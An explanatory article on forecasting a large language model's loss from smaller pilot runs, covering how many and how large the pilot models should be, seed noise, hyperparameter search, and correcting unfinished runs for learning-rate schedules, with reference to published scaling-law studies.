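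This makes sense if the hardest models to predict were often at the ends of the size range. Predicting the largest pilot model from the smaller ones requires extrapolation, so it tends to go badly even when the model is normal. That model is also the closest to the target and usually the most important to keep, so a developer who removes pilot models because they don't fit the others may be removing the most useful ones.

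### How many models, and how large

Choshen and colleagues advise training about five models, all of which can be small. More would make the forecast more robust. Five can be enough to fit a law with five constants because each run supplies many checkpoints, which show how loss falls as the number of tokens grows. The number of sizes mainly limits the estimates of E, A and α, so five sizes are two more than the minimum for these three constants.

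They also recommend giving each model a different size and seed, instead of repeating one size with several seeds. This covers a wider range of sizes with the same number of runs, and the straight-line example showed how much a wider range can reduce the variance. But a developer who trains each size only once has no direct measurement of seed noise, so when one point lies off the curve, it's hard to tell whether noise moved it or the curve is wrong.

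But the same researchers found plenty of evidence for using larger pilot models. All else equal, forecasts were generally most accurate when the pilot models were close to the target in size. Using every available model smaller than the target gave one of the lowest errors in each of the families they examined in detail. For a fixed number of pilot models, using larger ones usually improved predictions.

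The size of the pilot model did not have a strong effect on the error, and a larger one did not always reduce it. Error tended to fall as the number of models increased, and the best forecasts for GPT-3 used many, but a single poor run could reverse the trend. Adding a larger model to an existing set helped fairly consistently, which is unsurprising because it increases both the number of models and the size of the largest.

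The final recommendations are closer to a compromise than the caption to the grid suggests. Developers are advised to train pilot models that are as large as possible but to limit their tokens, and to train more models as well as larger ones. In the GPT-3 example, that would mean choosing the seven briefly trained models over the four small ones trained to the end.

Two other suggestions on the list are to use losses from throughout training except the beginning, and to train the target itself for about 30% of its tokens if the budget allows. Fits to whole training curves are usually more accurate than fits to the last part of each run. In the chart of this result, the end-only fits are on the right, as the caption and axis labels show, not on the left as stated in the main text.

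Choshen and colleagues also predicted the performance of the smallest model in a family from that of the largest ones. These forecasts generally worked if the researchers had enough models and at least 30–40% of each training run. According to MIT News, Choshen took this as evidence against the idea that small models are a "different beast" from large ones.

It's good evidence that the same curve can describe both. But predicting downwards is easier in one important way, because small models have losses well above the irreducible loss, E. An error in E therefore matters less for them than for a very large model, whose forecast depends heavily on E.

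### How well the dataset suits the question

The developers of these 485 models weren't trying to compare many small runs with a few large ones. An experiment designed for that comparison would give two sets of pilot runs the same compute, repeat each set with new seeds, and measure how much the forecasts varied. In the main families here, developers usually trained one model per size, so the researchers could choose which models to include but couldn't repeat the same set of runs with new seeds.

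More than 1,000 fitted laws therefore provide much less evidence than 1,000 separate experiments would. Within a family, most of the laws share runs and all of them predict the same target. If the target happened to finish with an unusually low loss, every forecast for it would look too high, and the designs that tended to predict low would appear best. The ARE ignores the direction of an error, so it would not reveal this.

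The small models in these families also differ from those a developer would normally train for a forecast. GPT-3's smallest model processed 2,400 tokens per parameter and its largest fewer than two. Because every size processed the same number of tokens, the small models save relatively little compute. A developer using a constant tokens-per-parameter ratio could train many more small models with the same compute than the GPT-3 contours suggest, but would also have to extrapolate the token term.

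OpenAI and DeepMind never released GPT-3 or Gopher, so the losses for those families presumably came from published charts, and errors in reading a chart add to the apparent noise. The main families are also old, dating from 2020 (GPT-3), 2021 (Gopher) and 2022 (OPT). A developer with a newer architecture and training recipe can't assume that its runs will be equally noisy or follow the same curve as closely.

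The study's most important limitation, which Choshen and colleagues acknowledged, is that they could not combine their results into one useful grid because the families cover such different sizes and ranges. As a result, they gave no general recommendation about which set of pilot runs gives the best forecast for a fixed amount of compute. They also left open how a developer should space the model sizes. Their preference for small, partially trained models is a judgement from looking at several families separately, and they did not measure an average advantage. According to MIT News, Jacob Andreas, one of the three researchers, said the results across families were noisier than expected.

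Later work suggests that better fitting methods remove only some of the error. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, tested a method that first uses differences between losses to cancel the irreducible loss. Its average error was 5.89% on held-out Pythia models and 10.22% on a second version of Pythia, which EleutherAI trained on the same text with duplicates removed. Both versions have the same range of sizes, so a small change in the training data can come with a large change in forecast accuracy.

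Another weakness of an ordinary fitted law is that it gives a single number with no indication of how uncertain it is. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on artificial scaling curves to predict a range of likely outcomes for a real one. A developer choosing between pilot plans needs this range because two plans can give the same central forecast with very different uncertainty.

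More runs might not have settled the matter either. Lourie and colleagues found that scaling laws fitted to small runs could extrapolate successfully across one order of magnitude, but further out even fits to 128 runs gave conflicting forecasts. They therefore warn against choosing between two kinds of model by comparing forecasts at very large scale.

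## Measuring noise and tuning the small runs

The comparison between a few large runs and many small ones left σ, the chance variation between otherwise identical runs, unknown. If runs with different seeds nearly always end at the same loss, extra runs have little noise to average out. Published figures range from about 4% of the loss to less than 0.1%, and they don't all measure the same thing.

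### Where the 4% floor comes from

Choshen and colleagues treated an error of about 4% as the best a scaling law can usually achieve, for two reasons. First, in published experiments where developers changed one feature of training, they found no widely adopted change with a benefit below 4%. For example, removing duplicates from Pythia's training text lowered the loss by roughly 5%, and doubling the training tokens of some 400-million-parameter models lowered it by about 4%. Second, they cited a 2021 paper by Sellam and colleagues that found variation of up to 3.5% between random restarts of the same model. That figure dates from the era of BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one.

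The first reason shows how large an improvement developers have cared about, not how much identical runs vary. The second does concern noise, but "up to 3.5%" is a maximum, which is usually well above the standard deviation.

### Seed noise in recent models

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained a 300-million-parameter model five times on the same 200 million tokens, with 16 passes over the data in each run. Each run used a new initialization and data order, and the final losses had a standard deviation of 0.0082. Their fitted law gives a loss of about 3.60 for such a model, so the noise was about 0.23% of the loss.

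They also varied one source of randomness at a time. New initializations alone gave a standard deviation of 0.0076, and new data orders alone gave 0.0072. The corresponding variances are 86% and 77% of the full variance, which sum to far more than 100%, so the two sources don't simply add. Either one is enough to make a run train differently, so fixing the data order makes pilot runs only slightly less noisy.

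Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, found less noise in a smaller model. They trained a model of about 50 million parameters on 6 billion tokens with five seeds, and the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0027. Their fitted law implies a loss of about 3.1, so the noise was about 0.09% of the loss. The noise was up to three times larger, or about 0.26%, when they used a higher learning rate (the size of the optimizer's steps) or a smaller batch.

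These two results don't show how noise changes with size. The larger model was noisier, but it was also trained on repeated passes over a very small dataset, and neither group reported seed noise at a second size. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the losses are normally distributed, the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. That is 0.14% to 0.66% for Kim's model and 0.05% to 0.25% for Ajroldi's, both far below 3.5%.

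### What this does to the choice between designs

Designs A and B from the worked example each use about 1% of the target's compute. A has three fairly large runs and B has 80 smaller ones. The table substitutes each noise figure for σ, treating the two older figures as if they were standard deviations.

| Noise figure | σ | Break-even c, straight line | A: standard deviation, three-constant curve | B: standard deviation, three-constant curve |
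|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choshen's floor | 4% | 0.011 | over 100% | 19% |
| BERT-era restarts | 3.5% | 0.010 | over 100% | 17% |
| Ajroldi, noisiest settings | 0.26% | 0.0007 | 10% | 1.2% |
| Kim | 0.23% | 0.0006 | 9% | 1.1% |
| Ajroldi, best settings | 0.09% | 0.0003 | 3.5% | 0.4% |

With a straight line, A is better in every row. The loss levels off towards its irreducible value, which gives a curvature c of roughly 0.018, above all the break-even values.

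With the three-constant curve, B is better unless its bias is large. If A has no bias, B stays better until its bias is almost as large as A's standard deviation. At 4% noise, hardly any bias would be large enough to make B worse, but at 0.09% noise, a bias of 3.5% would be enough. A developer can therefore tolerate less bias in a plan built on small models when the runs are less noisy.

Bias can exceed seed noise even in a short extrapolation. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted the Hoffmann equation to models of up to about 1 billion parameters and predicted the losses of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The typical error was 0.0174, or about 0.8% of the loss, more than six times the seed noise of their 50-million-parameter model. A formula in which the benefit of extra parameters depends on the number of tokens cut the error to 0.0056, or about 0.25%. Training more seeds but keeping the original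 equation would have reduced the error much less.

### Measuring each kind of noise

Besides seed noise, a measured loss can be off because the developer measures it on a limited sample of text and at a single point in the run, while the loss is still fluctuating.

Measuring the error from a limited test set requires no extra training. The developer computes one model's loss on each test sequence, then divides the standard deviation of those losses by the square root of the number of sequences. With 204,800 sequences, Ajroldi and colleagues got 0.00063, or about 0.02% of the loss. This error shrank as models grew and as they trained for longer. With only 1,024 sequences, the number Kim and colleagues used, the same calculation gives about 0.009, slightly more than the seed noise they measured.

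A small test set does less harm if the developer uses the same one for every model. An unusually hard sample then raises all the losses. Because the weights in the forecast add up to 1, a shared rise of 0.2% raises the forecast by only 0.2%, and the target's loss on that sample should rise by a similar amount. If the developer tests each pilot model on different text, the errors become independent, and extrapolation magnifies them just as it magnifies seed noise.

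Choshen and colleagues scored their forecasts on several late checkpoints instead of one because the loss fluctuates between checkpoints. A developer can measure this fluctuation from the training log. For three evenly spaced checkpoints late in the run, the developer adds the first and third losses and subtracts twice the second, which cancels any steady downward trend. If the fluctuations are independent, the variance of the result is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 times that of a single checkpoint. Averaging the squared result over many triples, dividing by 6 and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the fluctuation.

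Only seed noise requires new runs, and they can be small. In the earlier example, the developer had about 85 units of compute, where one unit is the compute for a 134-million-parameter run. Five runs at 34 million parameters use 0.3 units, or 0.4% of the total. Twenty use 1.25 units and narrow the 95% interval for the seed noise to between 0.76 and 1.46 times the estimate.

To check whether noise changes with size, the developer can train a second seed at each of the four sizes from 34 to 268 million parameters, which uses 5.3 units. Half the squared difference between the two losses at a size estimates the variance there. One pair gives only a very rough estimate, but the developer can average the pairs if the percentage differences look similar across sizes. The extra runs are useful in the fit either way. All these figures are for loss, and benchmark scores have their own noise.

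Knowing σ also helps to identify faulty runs. If seed noise is 0.2%, a pilot run that lies 2% off the curve is ten standard deviations from it. The cause is then more likely to be a problem with the curve, the software or the training settings than bad luck with the seed.

### Why poor tuning acts as a bias

Developers choose a run's hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, batch size and warm-up length, before it starts. One complete set of choices is a configuration. A scaling law describes the best loss a model of each size can reach, so a poor configuration makes the measured loss too high. Only seed noise can make it too low. Repeating a badly tuned run with 20 seeds therefore reduces the effect of seed noise, but the average loss is still too high.

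The effect on the forecast depends on how the error varies with model size. If every pilot loss is 2% too high, the forecast is also 2% too high. But suppose tuning is worst for the smallest models, so that the losses at B's four sizes are too high by 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%. The pilot models then appear to improve faster with scale than they do. A straight line gives a forecast loss that is 6% too low, and the three-constant curve gives one that is 4.4% too low.

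A bias of that size can determine which design is better. With seed noise of 0.09%, a well-tuned A has a standard deviation of 3.5%, and its forecast would be more accurate than B's. With noise of 0.23%, A's standard deviation is 9%, so B would still be better.

An error at a single size can change the forecast even more. With the three-constant curve, a loss that is 1% too high at only B's largest size raises the forecast by about 13%.

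Larger pilot models can also be tuned worse than smaller ones if the developer tunes only the smallest and copies its settings. Kim and colleagues tested this with weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero. The best value was 0.8 for their 150-million-parameter model but 3.2 at 600 million parameters, so when they used 0.8 at every size, loss no longer fell steadily as models grew. Their models were trained repeatedly on a very small dataset, which makes weight decay unusually important.

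In more ordinary training, the best settings still change with scale. According to the rules that Ajroldi and colleagues fitted, a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens needs about half the learning rate and four times the batch size.

Uneven tuning may have contributed to the disagreement between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups over how to divide extra compute between parameters and tokens. According to Lourie and colleagues, Porian and colleagues later traced it to several choices that affect small models most, including how to count parameters, how long to warm up the learning rate, and whether to tune hyperparameters separately at each scale.

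### How much searching small models need

In a paper that first appeared in August 2026, Lourie and colleagues tested directly how much tuning matters. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million to make decisions along the way, and kept a 268-million-parameter model for the final test. At each size they trained models with randomly chosen configurations of seven hyperparameters, using more than 800 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at the next two and 64 at the largest. They fixed the random seeds, so the runs differed mainly in their hyperparameters.

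They then fitted laws to the best results from smaller searches. With 4 configurations per size, they could see no scaling law. With 16, they still couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

No other change mattered as much. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable scaling laws. Choosing the best configuration separately for each number of training tokens halved the squared error on the test model, and learning-rate decay cut it by 98%, but the law was recognisable without either.

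Small models need so much searching because fewer configurations suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random configurations finished within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss (a measure that counts characters instead of tokens). At 134 million, 28.1% did. Those shares give the chance that at least one configuration in a random search comes that close:

| Configurations tried | 4M parameters | 134M parameters |
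|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 73% |
| 16 | 73% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 99.5% | almost 100% |

A margin of 0.1 bits per character is wide. English tokens average about four characters, so it is roughly 0.3 in loss per token, dozens of times the seed noise in either of the recent measurements. Getting close enough for an accurate forecast takes many more attempts.

Lourie and colleagues also worked out how quickly a random search closes the gap. Near the best configuration, loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from it. If M configurations fall in this region and seed noise is negligible, the best of them exceeds the true optimum by an average amount proportional to

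M^(−2/γ)

where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent directions in which a change of settings really affects the loss. If γ is 2, doubling the search halves the gap. If it is 1, doubling the search cuts the gap to a quarter. In their example, a search that needs 100 runs when γ is 2 needs only about 14 when it is 1, and about 858 when it is 3. They estimated that γ falls to about 1 as models grow.

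M counts only the configurations near the optimum. For fully trained models, the researchers applied the approximation to the best 8% of configurations at 4 million parameters and the best half at 134 million. At the smallest size, a search of 256 configurations therefore finds about 20 in the useful region, and a search of 4 usually finds none.

The formula also suggests a way to decide when to stop searching. When γ is 2, the remaining gap to the optimum is on average as large as the improvement from the last doubling of the search. When γ is 1, it is a third as large. If going from 128 to 256 configurations lowered the best loss by 0.5%, the developer should expect that loss to be between 0.2% and 0.5% above the optimum.

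Once many configurations are nearly tied, seed noise matters again, because the run with the lowest loss was probably both well tuned and lucky. The developer can correct for this by retraining that configuration with a new seed and using the new loss.

Another way to limit the effect of luck is to fit a smooth quadratic surface to the losses and take the settings at its lowest point. Ajroldi and colleagues compared this with picking the best run. Across four seeds, the best batch size averaged 48 sequences with a standard deviation of 18 when they picked the best run, and 44 with a standard deviation of 7 when they used the surface.

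Even a large search can fit within the compute budget at these sizes. With one run per configuration, trying 256 configurations at each of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters uses about as much compute as 21 runs at 134 million, or a quarter of the 85-unit budget. Trying the same number of configurations at 268 million parameters alone would take about 1,024 units. Lourie and colleagues also derived a rule for dividing runs among sizes, which gives the smallest models the most runs but not the most compute.

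### Unreliable, or only badly tuned?

Many researchers distrust scaling laws based on very small models. Lourie and colleagues cite the survey by Li and colleagues as finding that laws built from models of 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable. Li and colleagues also note that the smallest models in a study can be outliers, and that several groups had to drop them from their fits. On this view, small models behave differently from large ones, so developers should use larger pilot runs.

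Lourie and colleagues argue that small models follow the same law as larger ones once they are properly tuned. Their strongest evidence is that the same model sizes gave no law with 4 configurations and an accurate one with 256, so small size alone can't explain the failure with 4. With 256 configurations, the law fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters predicted the 268-million-parameter model with a typical error of 0.0045 bits per character. Few earlier studies could have searched as thoroughly, since 256 configurations at each of four sizes requires more than 1,000 runs.

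Their explanation is convincing for the range they tested, but not every search needs 256 random configurations. They searched learning rates across a ten-thousandfold range. A developer who already knew which tenfold range contained the best value would need only about a quarter as many.

Ajroldi and colleagues needed far fewer combinations of settings. They varied only the learning rate and the batch size, trying at least 15 combinations for each model size and number of tokens, and their better formula still predicted the 1.7-billion-parameter model's performance to within about 0.25%. But their smallest model had 48 million parameters, more than ten times as many as Lourie's smallest.

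Lourie and colleagues used one dataset and mostly one architecture, and other designs may need more searching. When they tried post-norm, the alternative to pre-norm, they ran about 500 configurations at both 4 million and 34 million parameters, and the resulting scaling law still seemed to need more tuning. Even their well-tuned laws disagreed when extrapolated much further, so tuning does not make small runs reliable for predicting models of every size.

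A developer with many small runs should therefore use most of them to test different configurations and only a few to repeat seeds. Choosing the best of several configurations reduces the tuning error, while averaging over seeds reduces an error that is already only a fraction of a percent. If the budget or schedule allows only four or five configurations per size and the developer has no trusted starting settings, somewhat larger pilot models are safer because more of their configurations perform nearly as well as the best one.

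## Using runs that have not finished training

A developer can stop pilot runs early to save compute, or include checkpoints from each run in the fit to get more data. Both methods fit the scaling law to partly trained models, which usually have higher losses than models that finished training on the same number of tokens.

### Why a checkpoint's loss is too high

Developers plan the learning rate for the whole run in advance. It rises from zero during a short warm-up and then falls, usually along a cosine curve that ends at about 10% of the peak. Because the curve has a fixed length, developers have to choose the number of training tokens before the run starts.

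A high learning rate makes fast progress but also makes the optimizer overshoot, which keeps the loss higher than it needs to be. As the rate falls, the parameters settle. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, found that during the decay in a family of small models, the weight updates became smaller while the loss fell faster, and the directions of successive updates mostly began to agree. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, measured the loss along the straight line between a model's parameters before and after a decay. The loss fell smoothly along the whole line, so the decay seems to take the model to the bottom of a valley it had already entered.

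*IMU-1* (2026), a report on training small language models, gives a final training loss of 3.125 with a cosine schedule and 3.188, or 2.0% higher, with a constant learning rate and no decay. The reported losses are all multiples of 1/64, probably because the software stored them at low precision, so the gap of 0.063 could be off by about 0.016.

To see how this affects a checkpoint, suppose there are two runs of a 1-billion-parameter model, one planned for 20 billion tokens and the other for 40 billion. Both use the same seed and data order, hold the learning rate constant after the warm-up, and lower it over the last 20% of their tokens. The final losses below are calculated from the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues published, and the losses before the decay are 2% higher, as in *IMU-1*.

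| Tokens processed | Run planned for 20B | Run planned for 40B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 billion | 2.61 | 2.61 |
| 20 billion | 2.53 (finished) | 2.58 |
| 32 billion | – | 2.52 |
| 40 billion | – | 2.45 (finished) |

The two loss curves coincide for the first 16 billion tokens because the runs are identical up to that point. Then the shorter run begins its learning rate decay, and its loss falls sharply to 2.53. The longer run's loss keeps falling slowly, reaches 2.58 at 20 billion tokens, and starts to fall faster only after 32 billion.

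If the developer treats the longer run's checkpoint at 20 billion tokens as a finished run, its loss is 0.05 too high. A finished run would need only 14 billion tokens to reach the checkpoint's loss of 2.58. The developer would also overestimate the benefit of extra data, because the longer run improves by 0.13 between 20 and 40 billion tokens, while the two finished runs differ by only 0.08.

With a cosine schedule, the error changes during the run. Near the start, almost none of the drop in loss from lowering the learning rate has happened. By halfway, the learning rate has fallen to 55% of its peak, so part of that drop has happened.

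A checkpoint can also differ from a short run in its warm-up, batch size and peak learning rate, which the developer chose for the full-length run. A shorter run might need different values.

### The dispute over Kaplan's allocation rule

The best-known argument about unfinished runs is over how to divide extra compute between parameters and tokens. Kaplan and colleagues favoured much larger models with only slightly more data, while Hoffmann and colleagues favoured increasing both in equal proportion.

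Hoffmann et al. pointed out that Kaplan et al. had used the same number of tokens and the same learning-rate schedule for every model. Losses recorded early in a 130-billion-token cosine schedule are higher than the final losses of runs whose schedules end at that point. Short training therefore looks less effective than it is, and Hoffmann et al. argued that this contributed to Kaplan et al.'s preference for larger models.

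"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" supports this claim with an experiment that used cosine schedules from 1 to 5 times as long as the run. Performance was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% too long. This shows that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best division of compute.

Hoffmann's group also used losses from within runs. In one of their three methods, they trained each model size with four learning-rate schedule lengths and found the lowest loss at each level of compute. All the points they selected came from the last 15% of a run, when the decay was nearly complete.

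Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested the explanation directly. They analysed more than 900 training runs, using models of 5 to 901 million parameters. Starting from a close copy of Kaplan's set-up, they corrected one feature at a time and measured the exponent a in the rule that the best model size grows as compute to the power a. These are the results on RefinedWeb, a dataset of web text:

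| Set-up | Exponent a | Growth in model size for 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of Kaplan's set-up | 0.835 | 6.8 times |
| Output layer included in the compute | 0.706 | 5.1 times |
| Shorter warm-up as well | 0.602 | 4.0 times |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.571 | 3.7 times |
| Decay removed, optimizer settings tuned for each size | 0.497 | 3.1 times |

Kaplan's original exponent was 0.88, and a later correction for batch size brought it down to 0.73. Hoffmann's was about 0.5.

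Matching the decay to each run lowered the exponent by 0.031, about 9% of the gap between the first and last rows. The other three changes account for the rest. Leaving out the output layer had understated the compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens at every size, so small models had to train for longer than was efficient to get past it. With Kaplan's large batches, small models received only a few hundred updates.

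The final set-up uses no learning-rate decay, yet it reproduces Hoffmann's rule almost exactly. Porian and colleagues also used it to predict the best model size for Chinchilla's compute, and their prediction was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

Decay matters so little here because the learning rate had barely decayed in any of the runs being compared. At every compute budget Porian's group tested, the best model had trained on at most 10 billion tokens. By then, a cosine schedule 131 billion tokens long has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%. If every candidate's loss is about 2% too high, the best candidate usually stays the same.

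Forecasting a target model's loss requires getting the level of the loss right as well as the ranking. In the same experiments, learning-rate decay lowered the loss substantially, and the benefit grew with compute. Porian's results therefore give more reason to trust unfinished runs for choosing a model size, but not for predicting how well the model will perform.

The older explanation is still in circulation. *Agentic Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, attributes Kaplan's rule to losses from early in training.

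### Evidence that checkpoints help anyway

Choshen and colleagues usually got better forecasts from whole training curves than from the ends alone, even without correcting for the learning rate. Leaving out the very beginning of training helped, though. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, the error was above 15% with every checkpoint included and fell to 4–10% without the first 10 billion tokens. Cutting less gave noisier results in preliminary tests, and cutting more made hardly any difference. They also suggest discarding roughly the first 10% of checkpoints, which is a larger cut for a long run, since 10 billion tokens is only about 3% of a 300-billion-token run.

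The early part of a run is a poor basis for predicting the rest because the loss often spikes or rises for a while. The Hoffmann equation has no term for these increases, so a least-squares fit adjusts the equation's constants to match early losses that are only weakly related to the target.

Much of the benefit of the later checkpoints probably comes from how developers trained these families. When every model processes the same number of tokens, D, a fit to the final losses alone can't separate the token term from the irreducible loss E. Checkpoints saved before the end of training add losses at smaller values of D. A developer who has already trained each size for several different durations benefits less from these checkpoints.

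The scoring may also have favoured fitting to whole curves, because the test included target checkpoints from as early as 30% of the way through training. A law that perfectly described finished runs would predict losses that are too low for those checkpoints. If the gap is about 2%, it can't explain an improvement from over 15% to under 10%, but it could change the result of a close comparison.

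Li and colleagues got more mixed results. Using their own models and Porian's, they compared fits to final losses, to all checkpoints, and to the checkpoints left after dropping the first 10%, 20% or 50% of each run. Including checkpoints sometimes made the fits more stable and brought them closer to Hoffmann's law, but the effect was unreliable and depended on other fitting choices. Closeness to Hoffmann's law is also weaker evidence than correctly predicting a larger model's performance.

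The strongest evidence for using finished runs comes from Lourie and colleagues, who found that decaying the learning rate cut squared error by 98%, making the typical error about seven times smaller.

The sizes of the errors help reconcile these findings. Lourie's best laws missed by about 0.01 in loss per token, so a gap like the 0.06 in *IMU-1* would have made them much less accurate. Choshen's forecasts were usually off by 4% or more, which is 0.1 for a loss of 2.5. With errors that large, more data can easily help more than a 2% bias hurts. Lourie's group also had hundreds of runs at each size, so they didn't need checkpoints to get enough data.

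A developer who wants an error below 1% therefore has to deal with the learning rate. If the pilot losses were all 2% too high, the forecast would also be 2% too high. But if learning-rate decay matters more as models grow, as Porian's results suggest, the forecast can be much further off. For example, if the losses at the four sizes of design B are too high by 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%, from smallest to largest, the forecast is 5.5% too high.

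Stopping design B's runs halfway to train twice as many would do more harm than good if the developer skipped the decay. At the noise level Kim and colleagues measured, the extra runs would reduce the standard deviation of the three-constant forecast from about 1.1% to 0.8%. Even a uniform bias of 2% from skipping the decay would be much larger than that improvement.

### Training part of the target

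A developer can also start training the target model and predict its final loss from the early part of its loss curve. Choshen's group found that this can work, but that a reliable estimate takes up to 30% of the full run.

The fit is simple because the model's size doesn't change. E and the parameter term merge into a single constant, which leaves three unknowns:

L(D) = K + B/D^β, where K = E + A/N^α

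A forecast made 30% of the way through a training run has to extrapolate to only 3.3 times as many tokens, a much shorter extrapolation than one from pilot models 8 times smaller than the target.

The loss also has little further to fall. For the 8.6-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, the Hoffmann equation gives 2.24 for a finished run with 30% of the planned tokens and 2.15 for the full run. Predicting 2.24 for the full run would be only about 4% too high. An error of a few percent is therefore a weak result for this method, although it would be respectable for a forecast from much smaller models.

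If the early checkpoints come from a phase with a constant learning rate, their losses are about 2% higher still, and roughly a third of the remaining fall in loss comes from the learning-rate decay. The curve fitted to the first 30% of training doesn't include that drop, so the developer has to estimate it from smaller runs or from a trial decay of the target itself.

*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* applies a similar method to further training of the Delphi models, scored by their loss on mathematical text. It fits the early part of each run with

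L(τ) = F + A·g(τ)

where τ is the fraction of the run completed and F is the predicted final loss. The function g falls to zero at the end of the run, and there are four versions of it: logarithmic, exponential, power-law and S-shaped. None includes the learning rate, so they can't anticipate a sudden late decay any better than the Hoffmann equation can.

The main drawback of partial training is that it uses up to 30% of the target's compute, compared with 1–2% for the pilot plans in earlier sections. That compute isn't wasted if the developer finishes the run, but switching to a different model size at that point would take much more. Partial training is therefore more useful for deciding whether to continue a run than for deciding what to train.

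### Constant rates with short decays

The most direct fix is to decay the learning rate fully from several points in the same run. The developer keeps the learning rate constant in the main run and saves checkpoints. From each chosen checkpoint, a short separate run lowers the rate to near zero and produces a finished model, while the main run continues at the high rate.

Hu and colleagues called this the warmup-stable-decay schedule. On a model with 36 million parameters, they started decays after 40, 60 and 80 tokens per parameter. A decay lasting 10% of the tokens matched or beat a cosine schedule of the same length, but one lasting 2.5% was too short.

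They then measured a scaling law with six model sizes, from 40 million to 2 billion parameters, and six decays for each, starting after 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 tokens per parameter. With decays of 10%, each size needs 60 tokens per parameter for the main run and 21 for the decays, or 81 in total. Training six separate models of each size to the same lengths would take 231, so the method gives the same 36 final losses for about 35% of the compute.

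Hägele and colleagues made a similar calculation for the models behind Hoffmann's scaling laws. They assumed that each model size had four runs, of 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter, for a total of 70 tokens per parameter. If each decay takes 10% of its run's length, a single main run can stop at 22.5 tokens per parameter, and the four decays add 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The total is then 29.5, or 42% of the original. By this estimate, the whole set of models would have taken 2.36 × 10²³ FLOPs instead of 5.59 × 10²³.

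For models of 33 to 360 million parameters, decaying the learning rate from different points in a single constant-rate run gave almost exactly the same losses as training separate cosine runs at 10, 20 and 30 tokens per parameter, and used about half the compute. The best constant rate was roughly half the best peak rate for a cosine schedule, so the old peak would be too high for a developer who switches from cosine to a constant rate.

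How long the decay should last is less certain. In Hägele's experiments, the benefit levelled off at about 20% of the run, but 5% was nearly enough in a long run of 20 billion tokens. *IMU-1* reports that a 20% decay matched the cosine schedule and that a 30% decay was slightly worse. Its 10% decay ended at 3.234, higher than the 3.188 without decay. A decay that is too short should still improve the model, only by less, so that result may reflect noise or a problem with the run. The developer should test a few lengths on a small model and then use the same fraction for the pilots and the target.

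The text used during the decay also matters. For their released models, Hu's group switched to a mixture with more high-quality data when the decay began. The final drop in loss then comes partly from the new data, and pilot runs that decay on the old mixture would not show that part.

Averaging a model's parameters over recent training steps can substitute for decaying the learning rate, and it takes less compute. Hägele's group averaged over windows of up to 2,500 steps. This cancels some of the overshooting, and it lowered the loss at every stage of a constant-rate run without additional training. The loss was still higher than with decay, so averaged checkpoints still somewhat overestimate the loss of a finished run.

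### Correcting for the schedule after training

If the pilot runs are already complete, the developer can put the learning rate into the formula instead. Tissue and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed an equation for the loss at step s:

L(s) = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − C·S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, so it measures how much training the model has had. S₂ measures how far the learning rate has fallen and for how long. L₀, A, α and C are fitted constants, and C here does not stand for compute.

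At a constant learning rate, S₂ is zero, S₁ grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the equation becomes an ordinary power law. When the learning rate falls, S₁ grows more slowly but S₂ increases, and the last term accounts for the extra drop in loss. Once the developer knows the constants, they can calculate what a checkpoint's loss would have been with learning rate decay.

Tissue and Wang report that fitting one or two training curves is enough to predict the loss at any step under other schedules. The fitted runs need to include some decay, because C cannot be estimated from a constant-rate run.

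Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, developed a more elaborate formula for the same purpose. It predicts whole loss curves from fewer than three training runs, including curves for schedules in which the learning rate jumps or rises again. They report that fitting a law for the final loss under a single type of schedule normally takes more than ten full runs.

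These formulas reduce one bias but may add another. An error in the predicted effect of the learning-rate decay applies to every corrected checkpoint, so it doesn't average out. A developer can check for this by training one or two runs through the end of the decay and comparing their losses with the corrected values.

Another method compares runs at the same stage of training, so that their learning rates have fallen by the same proportion. Qiu et al. and Bergsma et al. both reported in 2025 that loss curves from models of different sizes can coincide after rescaling. In a simple version, the developer subtracts the irreducible loss E from each point on a curve, divides the result by its value at the end of that run, and plots it against the fraction of training completed.

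The Hoffmann equation helps to explain why this can work. Suppose each model has the best size for its compute. Making it 1% larger and training it on 1% fewer tokens would lower the parameter term by α% and raise the token term by β%. At the best size these changes cancel, so

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two terms are therefore in the same ratio at every scale. After a fraction x of the tokens, the loss above E, divided by its final value, is

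(β + α·x^(−β)) / (α + β)

This contains neither N nor D, so every size follows the same curve. With Besiroglu's constants, the value halfway through is 1.14.

If the 8.6-billion-parameter model has a loss of 2.195 halfway through training, its loss is 0.378 above E. Dividing that gap by 1.14 gives 0.331, so the predicted final loss is about 2.15. An error of 0.03 in E would change this prediction by only about 0.004 if the ratio stayed at 1.14. A forecast from small models alone is much more sensitive to E.

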